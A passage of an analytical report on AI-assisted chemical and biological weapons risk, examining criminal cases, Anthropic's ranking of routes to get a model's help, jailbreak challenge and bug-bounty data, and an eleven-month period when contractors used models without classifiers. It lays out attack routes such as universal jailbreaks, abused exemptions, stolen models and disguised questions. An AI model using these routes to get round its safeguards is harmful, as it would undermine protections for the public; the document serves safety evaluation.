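Few other sources have published comparable disclosures. OpenAI's threat report of 8 October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, concerns two influence campaigns. Google does not appear to have published biological case studies like Anthropic's. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists the ChatGPT findings in its database of AI incidents. The entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), is an AI-generated summary with a warning not to treat it as the OECD's view, so it does not officially confirm the findings.

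### Criminal cases

No court or official body seems to have documented an attempted mass-casualty CBRN attack in which the attacker used AI. The nearest case is in Brazil, where police arrested a 36-year-old man in June 2026 after OpenAI alerted the FBI. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son’s Murder using ChatGPT* reports that he allegedly discussed killing his son and attacking schools, churches and police officers. Investigators say he also looked for information about poisons, including a toxin.

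The police found bottles of unidentified substances at his home and were still waiting for laboratory results when a court released him in August. They had not charged him, and his lawyer said the conversations were not serious. OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so the investigators could not tell how much ChatGPT had helped him. A developer would need those replies to count the case as evidence of uplift.

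A case in North Carolina is better documented but concerns a single intended victim. Prosecutors charged a woman in 2025 with trying to murder her husband, and a warrant affidavit cited in NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* states that she used ChatGPT to research harmful drug combinations. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. Even if the allegation were true, the case would provide little evidence about weapons of mass harm.

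Official evidence is much stronger for conventional attacks. An FBI criminal complaint describes how the main suspect in the 2025 bombing of a California fertility clinic researched explosives, and *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (NBC Los Angeles, 2025) reports that records from an AI chat program show some of this research. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism has identified at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Its analysis, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, also cites interviews in which Boko Haram militants described using chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics.

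Violent people are evidently willing to ask a chatbot for help. A developer should therefore assume that someone who wanted a chemical or biological weapon would ask too, and should not count unfamiliarity with AI as a barrier. But these cases can't show how many people want such a weapon, which is more uncertain.

### Why the absence of an attack says little

Nobody has confirmed a mass-casualty CBRN attack that relied on an AI model, but this hardly changes the estimate of such a rare risk. Righetti gives two annual rates for an epidemic, today's and one seven times higher with a much more helpful AI system. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in May 2025 should, after 19 months without such an epidemic, lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to 49.6 per cent.

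Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. If no attacks occur, the safeguards may have stopped a serious threat, or there may have been no threat to stop. Attackers may also have failed for other reasons or never tried. A developer therefore can't credit its classifiers for the absence of attacks, but removing them might allow attacks they had been preventing.

There has also been little time for misuse of the newest models to come to light. Anthropic's threat model for known weapons assumes a project lasting months, so someone who began with a model released in the summer of 2026 might still be working. A person who gave up after a model refused to help, or who tried in private and failed, would probably leave no public trace.

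Studying records of blocked and abandoned attempts would be more useful than waiting for an attack. Developers could publish how many accounts they investigated for each class of weapon, how many users kept trying after a refusal, and how many seemed to have relevant training. Outsiders could compare these figures from year to year to see whether the people asking were changing, though the figures would miss careful users.

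The attack record may become informative sooner for chemical weapons, because chemical events are more common. If AI tripled the number of chemical plots and attacks, the rise would probably show in START's database within a few years, although investigators would have to rule out a new insurgency as the cause.

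## Which routes to the model's help to close first

A capable model is of little use to an attacker if it refuses to answer. After deciding which weapon pathways matter most, a developer still has to decide which routes to the model's help to close first. Anthropic published two assessments of these routes, in May 2025 and February 2026.

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic set out to identify the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It did not promise to block every path, or to block any path completely. It also declined to set a numerical target, because there were no solid real-world statistics to base one on. Because Anthropic doesn't require strong protection against paths it considers unlikely, a mistake in ranking them could have serious consequences.

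### Why public jailbreaks come first

In February 2026, Anthropic described the "most salient and likely variant" of the threat as an attacker using a publicly known universal jailbreak to get persistent help with a weapon. "Publicly known" means that anyone could easily find the jailbreak with an internet search.

Anthropic assumes that a novice's project would take months and dozens of questions. A jailbreak that works on only one question would therefore leave them stuck at the next. One that makes the answers vague or wrong would not help much either, since a novice would struggle to spot the errors. A jailbreak is thus more dangerous the more of the subject it works across and the more of the model's ability it leaves intact.

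Public jailbreaks take priority over private ones because an attacker needs no special skill or contacts to get them. When Anthropic first committed to this standard, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. In February it said that many still worked on most AI models without classifiers. This evidence that jailbreaks were easy to get and use is firmer than what developers have for most of their judgments about weapons, but it doesn't show how many attackers used them.

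However, Anthropic does not compare the routes on the same basis. It gives public jailbreaks special attention because of the danger they would pose without its safeguards, but it calls several other routes unlikely partly because those safeguards are in place. Anthropic believes that effective public jailbreaks are rare while its classifiers are running. If so, another route may now be the most likely way to get the model's help, and a developer planning its next safeguard needs to know which one.

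### Would one session be enough?

Narrow or short-lived jailbreaks would matter much more if an attacker could get what they needed in a single session. In both documents, Anthropic raised the possibility that someone might get a detailed plan in one sitting, then spend months carrying it out without the model. In February it wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on this, but it still expected an attacker with months to spend to be far more likely to benefit from repeated advice.

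Anthropic's planning trial gives the worry some support. Participants had only two days, yet those with the model scored more than twice as high as those without it. But every plan contained critical mistakes, and a novice who stopped using the model after the first session would have to find them without its help.

thezvi accepts that sustained help probably raises the risk more, but thinks a single exchange could also provide substantial uplift. An attacker may face only one or two bottlenecks, and one good answer might remove one of them. Anthropic had argued that the model's poor strategic judgment made a single exchange unlikely to help much. He replies that the attacker may be missing a specific piece of knowledge, not a strategy.

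The assumption that an attacker needs sustained help from the model is reasonable for the novice in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons, but much weaker for an expert. A novice doesn't know in advance what will go wrong, so most of their questions will come up during the work, while a trained insider may know exactly which question to ask.

An early test shows how much this assumption matters. Before launching the safeguards, Anthropic held a public challenge in which red-teamers tried to get past an earlier set of classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. It reports that 339 people got past them on the first question, but only four went on to answer all eight. The classifiers therefore held back about 99 per cent of these people if an attacker needs all eight answers, but none if one answer is enough.

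Both readings need some caution because the 339 do not include people who failed at the first question, and some of those who stopped later may simply have lost interest.

As a fallback, Anthropic relies on classifiers that try to block brief requests as well as long projects, and on the tendency of many jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse. It also assumes attackers will want the kinds of help the classifiers are meant to detect. In 2025 it acknowledged that its protection was weaker against routes to CBRN weapons that it had not focused on. A mistake about which weapon pathways matter can therefore leave a gap in the safeguards even if nobody finds a jailbreak.

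### The routes Anthropic considers less likely

The February report lists seven other routes. Anthropic considers all of them less likely than a public jailbreak, but does not rank them against one another.

| Route | Anthropic's judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds a private universal jailbreak | Plausible | Extensive red-teaming found only a limited number, and most seemed to weaken the model's answers |
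| The attacker gets a private jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely | Every buyer would have to keep it secret, and the purchase could expose the attacker |
| The attacker abuses a trusted user's exemption | Unlikely, "though not implausible" | Anthropic vets these users and monitors their use |
| The attacker steals the model | Very challenging for most attackers | Anthropic's security |
| The attacker uses a copy that someone else stole and released | Unlikely | The theft is difficult, and Anthropic would have to fail to notice the copy and shut it down |
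| Redacted | — | — |
| The attacker asks innocuous-seeming questions | Unlikely | Anthropic designed its classifiers to limit this tactic |

Part of the argument about black markets is that Anthropic pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, so anyone who buys one could report it and collect the reward. A seller would have to sell only to people who would rather keep the jailbreak than claim the money, and the attacker would have to be one of them. This makes a large open market unlikely, but people who trust each other could still trade jailbreaks privately.

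Trusted-user exemptions are the route most likely to grow, because Anthropic expects to grant more of them. In February one life sciences company could already have up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to provide its government product, without requiring classifiers, to as many authorised users as it had capacity for. Millions of people hold the necessary security clearances. Vetting for those clearances is strict, but an attacker needs only one exempt person's login or cooperation. In November 2025 Anthropic began granting exemptions at large organisations to individuals who could show a need, instead of to the whole organisation. This gives an attacker fewer people to exploit, and scientists who need access can still get it.

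Ranking by likelihood alone undervalues protection against theft, because a developer can repair a jailbreak but can't add a classifier to a stolen model running on someone else's computers. A theft ten times less likely than a new jailbreak could still do more harm if the thief could use the model for years. thezvi objects that Anthropic still leaves state attackers outside the scope of its security standard, even though its most capable internal model would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands.

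The low ranking of innocuous-seeming questions also depends on who the attacker is. For trained attackers, this route may belong near the top. A novice may not know how to disguise a dangerous task, but Anthropic says that sophisticated actors can make one look like ordinary research. McPhillips reports that the scientists in Anthropic's September case studies had obscured the purpose of their work, but nobody has shown that they intended harm.

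### How well have the safeguards held?

The 2025 challenge is the most detailed public evidence on how much work a universal jailbreak takes. Anthropic estimates that the four successful red-teamers each spent at least 33 hours and averaged 50. Their methods did not transfer easily between questions. Even after someone had got past seven questions, the last took at least three more hours.

The red-teamers also had an automatic grader that scored their answers, and on one question they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. An attacker would not have this grader, so they would not know which answers were wrong.

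It is less clear how much the jailbreaks weakened the model. Across the eight questions, passing answers scored on average about 69 per cent as high as those of a model without safeguards. Anthropic points out that people moved on as soon as they reached the passing mark, so part of the gap may be due to their stopping early. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's.

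These results came from chemical questions and from classifiers that Anthropic never deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and designed to block fewer legitimate requests, so they may be easier to get past.

Anthropic gets more recent evidence from its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. By February, more than 100 people a month were taking part on average, and the top reward had risen from $26,000 to $45,000. Participants try to get answers to eight harmful biological questions that the classifiers should block. Anthropic also pays smaller rewards for narrower jailbreaks, which keeps people involved even if they never find a universal one.

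In 2025 Anthropic forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. The total depends on how often people find jailbreaks and how long each one takes to fix. If each took ten days, the forecast would allow three to seven a year. A single jailbreak that took eleven weeks to fix would exceed even the higher figure.

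Even if the forecast held, a patient attacker could get a lot of help. Access on one day in every five to ten would give them 9 to 18 days over a three-month project, enough time to ask dozens of questions. They couldn't always get help when they needed it, but intermittent access might still amount to sustained help.

The record so far has been better than the forecast. In February Anthropic said it knew of no public universal jailbreak that had appeared since it launched the new classifiers in May 2025. This is fairly strong evidence about public jailbreaks, because they are easy to find, but much weaker evidence about private ones. The firms that Anthropic pays to watch criminal forums had found none either, but Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

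Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it learned about through its bounty and outside testers. It did not publish the times, but in 2025 it had expected to make many fixes within ten days. It also gave less priority to *offline monitoring*, in which more powerful classifiers check conversations after they happen, because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. This monitoring was supposed to help show whether people were using jailbreaks in practice, so cutting it back made a lack of known cases less reassuring.

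Paid volunteers may also miss what a skilled attacker could find. According to thezvi, the August report shows that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. He doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what is possible.

Anthropic aimed to make its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined. In October 2026 it announced that it had met this goal ahead of schedule, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Automated testing should help Anthropic find weaknesses sooner, but success on eight familiar questions may not carry over to others. The testing also covers only whether someone can get past the classifiers, so it does not help when the classifiers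 are not running.

### The route that was missing from the list

While Anthropic was testing its classifiers in this way, the contractors who gave feedback on its models were using them without classifiers. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that this lasted eleven months, until April 2026, and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging of dangerous exchanges. Anthropic therefore had no record to alert it to misuse and had to search the original conversations afterwards. It concluded that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied the contractors.

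The February list did not properly cover this route. The nearest entry was abuse of a trusted user's exemption, but Anthropic described those users as customers. It thought such abuse unlikely partly because it vetted and monitored those customers itself. It had left the vetting of contractors to outside vendors, whose screening was often weak.

The last entry on the list is broad enough to include the contractors, since it covers anyone who gets significant help without using the other routes. Anthropic considered that route unlikely because its classifiers would limit it, but the classifiers were off on these platforms.

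Anthropic has since ruled out that the redacted entry covered the contractors. It wrote in August that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so the company had overlooked this route rather than hidden it from readers.

In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic wrote that it would treat any time when its classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions as worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available. It expected such events to be rare, but when it published the footnote, the classifiers had already been off for the contractors for about nine months. Anthropic had forecast that the less serious problem, a public universal jailbreak, would occur on at most one day in five to ten.

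To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

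This is good evidence that open misuse was not widespread, but weaker evidence that there was none, because the search could have missed a disguised request. A real attempt would also be hardest to recognise among the red-teaming conversations, where people ask harmful questions as part of their job. If the 378 included one such attempt, there was a 92 per cent chance that staff did not read it.

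Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning again relies on the sustained-help assumption. It also overlooks how long people had access, since someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, far more than the dozens that Anthropic thinks a novice would need.

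A second incident involved the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the credential gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. thezvi thinks it unlikely that the contractors used the model for biological weapons. He concludes from the two incidents that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead.

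### How the risk rating changed

In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it changed the February rating to "low". Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible".

Raising the rating can be justified even without clear misuse, because discovering a gap can show that the risk was higher than the company thought. Anthropic also said that the discovery made it more likely that other gaps of this kind existed. The size of the change is hard to judge because, as thezvi notes, "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions.

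The list went wrong because Anthropic built it around ways of defeating or avoiding safeguards that it assumed were running. A developer could also start from its own systems, listing every place where people can reach a model and checking that the safeguards work there. In February, Anthropic was already doing part of this by regularly sending identical test questions through its own platform and those of Amazon and Google to check that each blocked the same content. If it had included the contractors' platforms, the test would probably have revealed the gap the first time it ran.
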